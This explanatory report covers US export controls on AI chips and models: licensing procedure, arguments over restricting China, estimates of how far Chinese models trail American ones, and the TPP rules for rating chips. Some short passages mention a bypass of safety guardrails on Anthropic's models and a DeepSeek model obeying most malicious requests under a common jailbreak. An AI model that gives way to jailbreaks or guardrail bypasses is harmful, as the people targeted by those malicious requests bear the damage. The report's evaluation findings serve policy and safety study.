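# Export controls on AI and the publication of reports on AI dangers

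## Background: chips, models, risk reports and the law that restricts them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or passing them to foreign persons, without a government licence. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced computer chips that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied one to AI models themselves, in an order to the American developer Anthropic. Governments and companies also test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and must then decide how much of their findings to publish.

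Both debates concern who may have or know about a dangerous capability, and both weigh security against the benefits of openness. Keeping chips from a rival country slows its military research, but it also deprives domestic chip makers of a market and foreign scientists of a tool. Withholding a test result may deny attackers a hint, but it also keeps that hint from the people who defend networks. Findings about AI dangers can also lead to export controls. According to press accounts summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order followed a US company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's models.

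### Chips, models and published knowledge

Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it. Training means running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Developers then run the finished model each time a user asks it a question. Training needs far more chips. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, it occupies thousands of them for weeks or months. According to AFP's November 2026 report *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, some Chinese companies already ran their models on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, but until recently they largely preferred the more powerful chips of the American company Nvidia for training.

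Chips suit a licensing system fairly well because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and officials can rate them with a number. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

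A company does not have to own a chip to use it, though. After Washington tightened its rules in 2023, many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, AFP reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, responded in November 2026 with a rule on such rentals. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

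A model can reach a foreign user in two ways. One is as a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the weights and the model's architecture, the plan by which a computer uses those numbers, together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and can try to train its safeguards away. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and a developer cannot recall copies once they are out.

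The other way is access through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program calls on another. The user sends text over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, but it cannot fully prevent distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so the accusation comes from an interested party.

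The difference between weights and access matters in law. The Biden administration included a control on weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry relied widely on those opinions and that the June 2026 order rested on the opposite view.

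Export law largely exempts published knowledge of what models can do. The exemption for "fundamental research" covers basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* adds that research using publicly available information also needs no licence. A technical finding that may need a licence while a company keeps it secret therefore generally needs none once the company has lawfully published it. Officials who want less published have to use other means, such as classifying a result, ending a series of publications or asking a company to leave something out.

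### How a US export control works

In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of cloth-making machinery, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the ban (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress authorised the President to control exports of military equipment. Congress adopted a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949. Later statutes kept expiring, and from 1994 presidents kept the controls in place almost entirely through emergency powers, until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the controls a permanent basis.

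ECRA covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department licenses most weapons under a separate law. BIS writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

Exporters can check whether BIS controls an item by consulting the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. A listed item does not necessarily need a licence for every destination. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips needed licences for about 40 countries. They also needed a licence for any buyer, wherever located, if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or certain other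 restricted countries. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary therefore needed a licence even if the subsidiary was in a country outside the 40.

An unlisted item may still need a licence. Nearly all items of American origin are "subject to the EAR", and so are foreign-made items with more than a small share of American content. BIS can refuse a licence for an ordinary unlisted product if the buyer is a foreign military or is involved in weapons proliferation.

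BIS then has nine days to decide an application, return it, seek more information or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and is treated as having no objection if it does not respond. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The agencies must finish within 90 days, though requests for information can pause the count and the President has no deadline. If BIS refuses a licence, it must tell the applicant the legal grounds, and the applicant may appeal, for instance by showing that a foreign supplier readily sells something of comparable quality. The Congressional Research Service described this procedure in 2021. BIS processed licences more slowly than usual in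 2025 and the first half of 2026, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), attributed partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

The standard officials use to judge a licence application can open or close a market, even when the control list stays the same. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from refusal, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products from the stricter standard to the looser one for buyers in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The change allowed sales that had been nearly impossible, though sellers still needed a licence and an independent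 laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

A court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each criminal violation of export controls. BIS can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export.

An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California hires an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, and it would need a licence to send certain chip designs to India, it also needs one before it shows her those designs. It no longer needs the licence if she becomes a US citizen or permanent resident. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13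 Export* (2016) leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program that ordinary users run. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all applications, and about 44 percent of them concerned Chinese nationals. The concept affects AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers, and the June 2026 order initially covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

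The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for a named transaction or item without changing the published rules, by sending one company an is-informed letter, which is usually unpublished. Each letter sets out which items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply, according to the bureau's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). A company that ignores its letter faces the same penalties as for any other violation, while a competitor that has received no letter may carry on.

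Such letters appeal to officials because they are quick. BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it issued its general rule on chips for China that October. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a lawyer who saw BIS increasingly using the letters to act on new technologies before its own rule-making. The lawyer objected that the items are not on the control list and that exporters are not treated equally. The objection has some force, since a company cannot plan around a requirement it cannot look up. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind.

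### Risk reports and who writes them

A risk report is any document that describes a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or incidents involving it. A typical report gives results from tests of whether the model can find unknown flaws in software, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out long tasks without supervision. It may also describe how the model behaved when testers gave it a chance to deceive them, how well its safeguards withstood deliberate attack, and why the developer judged the model fit for release. Some reports give only a score, while others explain the method behind it. The method is often what other researchers most want to see and what a security official would most want to withhold.

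Developers write most of these documents. The best known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes along with a new model. The people who write it know the model better than anyone outside the company can, but they work for the firm that is about to sell it.

Government institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries also test models, usually by agreement with the developers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 allows American companies to volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release. The order also calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and the law firm King & Spalding concluded in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that at least part of the government's evaluation would not be public. The main American testing centre also stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

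Risk reports also come from outside evaluators. Some test a model through the same API that customers use, while embedded evaluators work inside the company and have access to its unreleased models. Closer access lets evaluators see more, but the company usually sets the terms, which can limit what the evaluators may publish.

### The main actors

- BIS writes and enforces the EAR, although by its own account the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote its November 2026 rule on rented computing.
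- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, with $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Press reports since October 2026, such as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
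- Congress passed ECRA and can amend it. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several bipartisan bills to close what its members see as loopholes in the controls on China, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).
- Anthropic develops the Claude models, among them Mythos and Fable, the subjects of the June order. Controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors, while controls on models cost it customers.
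- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the same commercial stakes, and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.
- Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want for training, and loses sales when the United States tightens its controls.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are leading Chinese developers, and all four have released open-weight models.
- Huawei makes chips that compete with Nvidia's in China, and stands to gain customers when Nvidia's are hard to get.
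- China's Ministry of Commerce administers that country's own export controls.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's model-testing body, with about eight times CAISI's budget.
- The European Commission's AI Office oversees the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.
- METR, a non-profit research group in California, tests how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own.

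## The case for and against restricting AI exports

Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on selling AI chips to China, while Nvidia wants it to loosen them, and each company would profit from the policy it recommends. Controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and, when chips are in short supply, leave more for buyers elsewhere, including Anthropic. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge in April 2025 after BIS required a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic has also turned away some business by refusing, since September 2025, to serve firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies headquartered in China or other restricted regions, according to its Senate testimony (Chhabra 2025).

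### Computing power as a bottleneck

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a widely discussed case for the controls in January 2025. DeepSeek had just come close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost, and some commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, drew the opposite conclusion. His company developed the case further in a policy paper, Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The basic argument is about quantity:

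1. A developer with more computing power can train better models and serve more users.
2. American and allied companies make most of the best chips, and China will not be able to replace them in quantity for years.
3. The United States and its allies can keep most of those chips from Chinese developers.
4. Controls therefore limit what Chinese developers can train and deploy.

To support the first premise, Anthropic says most past gains in AI capability came from using more computing power. It grants that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but the US government has little control over these. Chhabra therefore called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

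Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because scarcity had taught Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had only matched American models that were seven to ten months old, and had saved much less money than people claimed. Gregory Allen, in testimony to a House committee in 2025, explained that the famous cost figure of about $5 million excluded the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, the fine-tuning after it, and the cost of running the model for users.

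Anthropic adds that efficient methods do not replace computing power, since researchers need chips to run the many experiments that lead to those methods. A company with ten times as many chips can also adopt a rival's method and keep its tenfold advantage. This is a good argument about discovering methods, but copying one takes less computing power because a follower can skip the experiments that failed.

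Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it labels the second estimate speculative. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150 points and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) has 148. If the estimates are right, Moonshot nearly reached OpenAI's level less than six months later with under a tenth of the computing power. Distillation and methods that had become public in the meantime may each explain part of the difference in computing power. Either way, controls look unlikely to keep a given capability out of China permanently. They can at best delay it, so the case for them depends on how useful a delay would be.

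### What a lead would be for

Amodei's answer is that a delay could matter a great deal if it came at the right time. His reasoning has these steps:

1. AI may within a few years become powerful enough to alter the balance of power among states.
2. Whoever leads at that point can set the rules for its use, and may be able to extend the lead, because AI systems will help to build better AI systems.
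3. Democracies would use that position better than the Chinese Communist Party would.
4. The United States should therefore keep its lead, and chip controls are the main means of doing so.

Amodei's January 2025 essay contrasts a "bipolar" world, in which both the United States and China have very powerful AI, with a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies have it. He said only that a temporary lead might become a durable one. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government closes the gaps in the chip controls and stops distillation, two measures that would benefit the company.

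404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* scornfully summed up the choice as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. The essay offers little to a reader who wants neither. But someone who accepts the first two premises still has to choose. Anthropic points to China's use of facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang as a reason to care who comes first.

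A lead might also allow more time for safety work. Anthropic argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies on both sides rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful if they took the lead. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

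This argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. The chip controls do not require any American company to slow down, and American companies also race one another. Amodei seems to accept part of this. In a 2026 policy essay, he listed chip controls among the measures that keep options open, and wrote that such measures "are not enough".

### Military and cyber use

A third argument for export controls concerns current military uses of AI, so it does not depend on forecasts of transformative AI. China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese models, and Anthropic says that they use DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyber operations. A state can put a new model to military use within weeks. If having fewer chips makes Chinese models later and weaker, controls also delay the weapons that use them. The Biden administration reasoned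 similarly in January 2025. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the Commerce Department cited the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and human rights abuses.

Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

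Controls on chips affect models that developers have yet to train, but they do little to stop an army from using an existing one. An army can download a DeepSeek model and run it on a modest number of processors, which Chinese manufacturers can supply.

Even a short delay helps defenders, however, as Britain's testing body, AISI, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A head start of a few months would be useful for this work regardless of who "wins" in AI.

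Amodei has also put the military case much more strongly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that when the Trump administration moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison assumes what he needs to show. A nuclear weapon has one use, while most buyers of an H200 want it for ordinary commercial work, and the dispute is over how much sales to the other buyers would add to China's military capability.

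### Do controls build up China's chip industry?

Opponents of export controls say the controls have given Chinese developers a reason to use domestic chips, which helps Chinese chip makers improve. Chip makers improve by selling, because customers find the faults, write software and pay for the next generation. While Chinese developers could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to struggle with domestic chips, whose software Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

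Some Chinese executives and investors also say that American restrictions are pushing China toward domestic technology. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP in November 2026 that the restrictions were "a huge boost" to replacing foreign products with Chinese ones. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, expected the change to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software worked well together. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips.

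Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Despite this funding, Chinese manufacturers still cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Controls on chipmaking tools may therefore slow China's chip industry more than controls on chips speed it up.

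Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips long before 2022, but the companies largely preferred Nvidia's for training until recently. The timing is therefore evidence of the state's motives, but little evidence of the companies'. Opponents of the controls, however, need to show that continued sales would keep China dependent on American chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whom Anthropic quotes, dismissed the idea that importing those chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, China would buy American chips and still build its own industry.

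### Lost sales, standards and allies

The American industry's best-known objections date from January 2025 and concern the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would cover technology already found in gaming PCs, as FedScoop reported. Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for software and AI companies, said the rule threatened to break up supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, argued that the United States should want the world to build on American chips and models, and that customers it refused would turn to Huawei.

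Opponents of export controls argue on economic grounds that foreign sales fund research, and that programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with Nvidia's chips. In their view, a country that loses those customers loses the revenue and, later, its influence over technical standards.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected export controls on AI to encourage foreign substitutes, according to *US export controls on AI models, chips feared to harm global AI*, a January 2025 article from the Chinese outlet SHINE. He cited two precedents. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, but the White House largely dropped the restrictions in 1999 after American companies complained that they were losing business. The United States also restricted exports of remote-sensing satellites, and other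 countries built their own satellite industries.

How well these precedents fit depends on the product. Any competent programmer abroad could write encryption software from published mathematics, but advanced chips come from a handful of companies in a few allied countries and require machines that China has so far failed to copy. Satellites are a closer match for chips because they are also hard to build, yet foreign substitutes for them did appear. Model weights resemble encryption software more than chips do, because they are files and several Chinese companies can already produce something similar.

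Critics of the Diffusion Rule can also support controls on China. The rule left 18 close allies largely free to buy and put limits on most others, including Israel, India and Poland. Poland's digital minister called it "incomprehensible". The Biden administration replied that the rule kept access open for countries that agreed to security conditions, and that officials would start from a presumption of approval until a country's purchases passed its allocation. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, speaking on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, thought the rule might reduce the number of licences, because a large cloud company could get one approval for data centres around the world.

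The worry about allies returned after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which temporarily cut off foreign users from its newest models. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could switch off AI overnight, both the economies building on American models and the American companies would suffer. Customers can turn to Chinese models instead. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base.

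Price and open weights probably account for much of this. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so they are probably sensitive to price, and Anthropic says that large businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones. The figures do show that foreign customers who distrust American supply can switch to other models. This is evidence against controls that reach allies, but much weaker evidence against controls that apply only to China.

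### Does restricting China feed a race?

Some critics fear that export controls make AI more dangerous by turning its development into a contest between states. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to keep their country permanently behind, China may spend more on AI, share less about safety and release models sooner. American officials may also reject safety rules that could threaten the lead the controls are supposed to protect.

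Anthropic claims nearly the opposite. It sees the danger in a close race, and argues that a wide American lead would ease the pressure and improve the prospects for safety talks with China. Both accounts are plausible, and which is right depends largely on the size of the lead. Delaying a release by three months for more testing is a serious risk for a company that is four months ahead, but not for one that is two years ahead.

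Anthropic's own scenarios pose a problem for its argument. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, which it describes as "neck-and-neck", Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. It estimated that American systems led by "at least several months" in 2026. If a lead of a few months counts as neck-and-neck, more than three years of controls had not yet produced the comfortable lead on which the safety argument depends. Anthropic blames weak enforcement. Meanwhile, the United States has suffered whatever diplomatic harm the controls cause without getting the benefit.

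### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators usually express Chinese models' lag behind American ones in months. They find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the time between the two release dates.

CAISI (2026) published the most detailed comparison in May, on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

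p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted each model's ability into a score, with every extra 200 points roughly tripling its odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

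DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In one mathematics competition V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so close to the maximum that the test could show little difference between them. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot train for questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

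In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from December 2025 overall and an Anthropic model from February 2026 on cyber tasks. UK AISI tested the same model on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, including one attack with 32 steps. It estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The network attacks showed the longer lag, but UK AISI considered them weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also cautioned that open-weight developers might not reproduce the large jump that two American models had made in April 2026.

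| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
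| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, but its findings are more credible because Epoch and the British institute reached figures in the same range. The rows do not form a trend, however, because some compare countries and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but China also has closed models and the United States has open ones. The October figure, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is higher than the British figure from July, but the two are based on different tests,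 so they cannot show whether the gap widened.

The same gap in capability can also translate into different numbers of months. Epoch's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, which it likens to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Results can also vary by task. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, by contrast, described a large American lead in coding agents (programs that carry out long software tasks by themselves) and no sign that it was closing.

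### Chip shortages and Chinese output

Anthropic's paper cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who say a shortage of chips is their main constraint and blame export controls for it. After the November 2026 rule on rented computing, Chen described the combined effect of chip restrictions and American measures against distillation as a short-term "total lockdown". His online post, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely before someone took it down. Zhang expected acute pressure on training large models and building data centres. But Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, said that companies that only build applications on existing models had hardly noticed the restrictions.

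Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call the controls futile to influence Washington. Executives who say they are short of computing power could also have ulterior motives, since a shortage excuses a weak model and supports a request for subsidies. But their statements are more credible because they match what their companies have done. The companies have rented computing power abroad despite the trouble and legal risk.

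Estimates of Chinese chip production are less certain. By one analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which Anthropic cites, Huawei will make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, measured in total processing performance. Huawei's share could fall even as its output grew, if Nvidia's grew faster. The estimate depends on both companies keeping to their plans, and it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side and those of Huawei's domestic rivals on the Chinese side. Even if the true figure for all Chinese makers were several times higher, China would still produce far less computing power than the United States.

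Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Training a model is harder than running one, so these claims matter more than the July report in The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that GLM-5.2 ran on domestic chips. Wu's statement does not establish how many chips Alibaba used, how much longer the training took or how good the models will be. The claims are consistent with Epoch's forecast, which expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for several years and to train on domestic ones, at extra cost, when they could not get them.

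### The missing comparison

Both sides cite the lag as proof. Opponents say that China is only months behind, so the controls have failed. Supporters say that China is still behind, so they work. Neither conclusion follows, because the effect of the controls is the difference between two lags:

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls.

Evaluators have measured how far Chinese models trail US models, but not how far they would trail without export controls. Epoch puts the average lag at seven months. If the lag would have been one month without controls, the controls added six months. If it would have been seven months anyway, they added nothing. If scarcity led Chinese engineers to find methods they would otherwise have missed, the lag without controls might have been nine months, in which case the controls shortened it by two months.

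Several factors shorten the observed lag without showing that a well-enforced control would fail. Allen told Congress that Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with reduced capabilities, to stay within the limits of the 2022 rule. Chinese companies smuggled some chips and rented others. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud providers, including Oracle and Google. Distillation let laboratories copy abilities that they might not have had the chips to develop. Supporters are right to raise these points, but if they treat a long lag as proof that controls work and a short one as proof that controls need tightening, no result could count against the controls.

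A lack of money would also hold Chinese companies back, even in an open market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is too little for it to have matched Anthropic's spending even without export controls. Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete, as well as the chips.

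Comparing Chinese companies with one another would provide better evidence. The November 2026 rule should hurt laboratories that rented American chips abroad much more than those that had already moved to domestic ones. If the first group falls further behind in 2027 and the second does not, the controls are the likely cause. Other factors could also explain such a result, since American companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, and laboratories that rented abroad may also have relied more on copying.

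## How the United States controls AI chips and rented computing

The American rules sort chips mainly by speed, so a company starts by calculating a chip's speed to find out whether it may sell the chip to China. BIS has changed the limits repeatedly since October 2022. Some changes blocked a way Chinese buyers had found to get American computing power, while others let Nvidia return to a market it had lost.

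### How the rules rate a chip

TPP counts one kind of calculation. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI models spend most of their running time on such operations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the exact formula:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × bit length.

The factor of two is there because each operation contains a multiplication and an addition. Chip makers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so anyone working from an advertised speed can skip the doubling.

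The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and sell them to be wired together. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List combines the two measures:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
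| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 814 square millimetres.

- TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- Performance density = 15,832 / 814 ≈ 19.4

The H100 is therefore at more than three times the upper limit. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has a die of the same size but performs only 148 trillion operations per second.

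- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the chip would still fall in the lower tier if its density reached 3.2, but its density is below that. On these measures, an exporter could sell the H20 to China without a licence.

TPP leaves out memory, however. A chip that runs a finished model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so fast memory can be as useful as fast arithmetic. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

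### The rules of 2022 and 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022, to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which had slower connections, so that it could keep selling to China.

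In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the other changes. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, and it required advance notice for some chips below the main limits. It also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The rule also introduced the test of where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. Nvidia responded to the new limits with the H20 chip.

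The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. To control the spread of computing power, including to countries that might pass it on, the rule created a worldwide licence requirement with three tiers of countries. The top tier was the 18 close allies. Each country in the middle tier, such as India or Poland, had a national cap on total TPP. The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, and exporters could expect to be refused licences for them.

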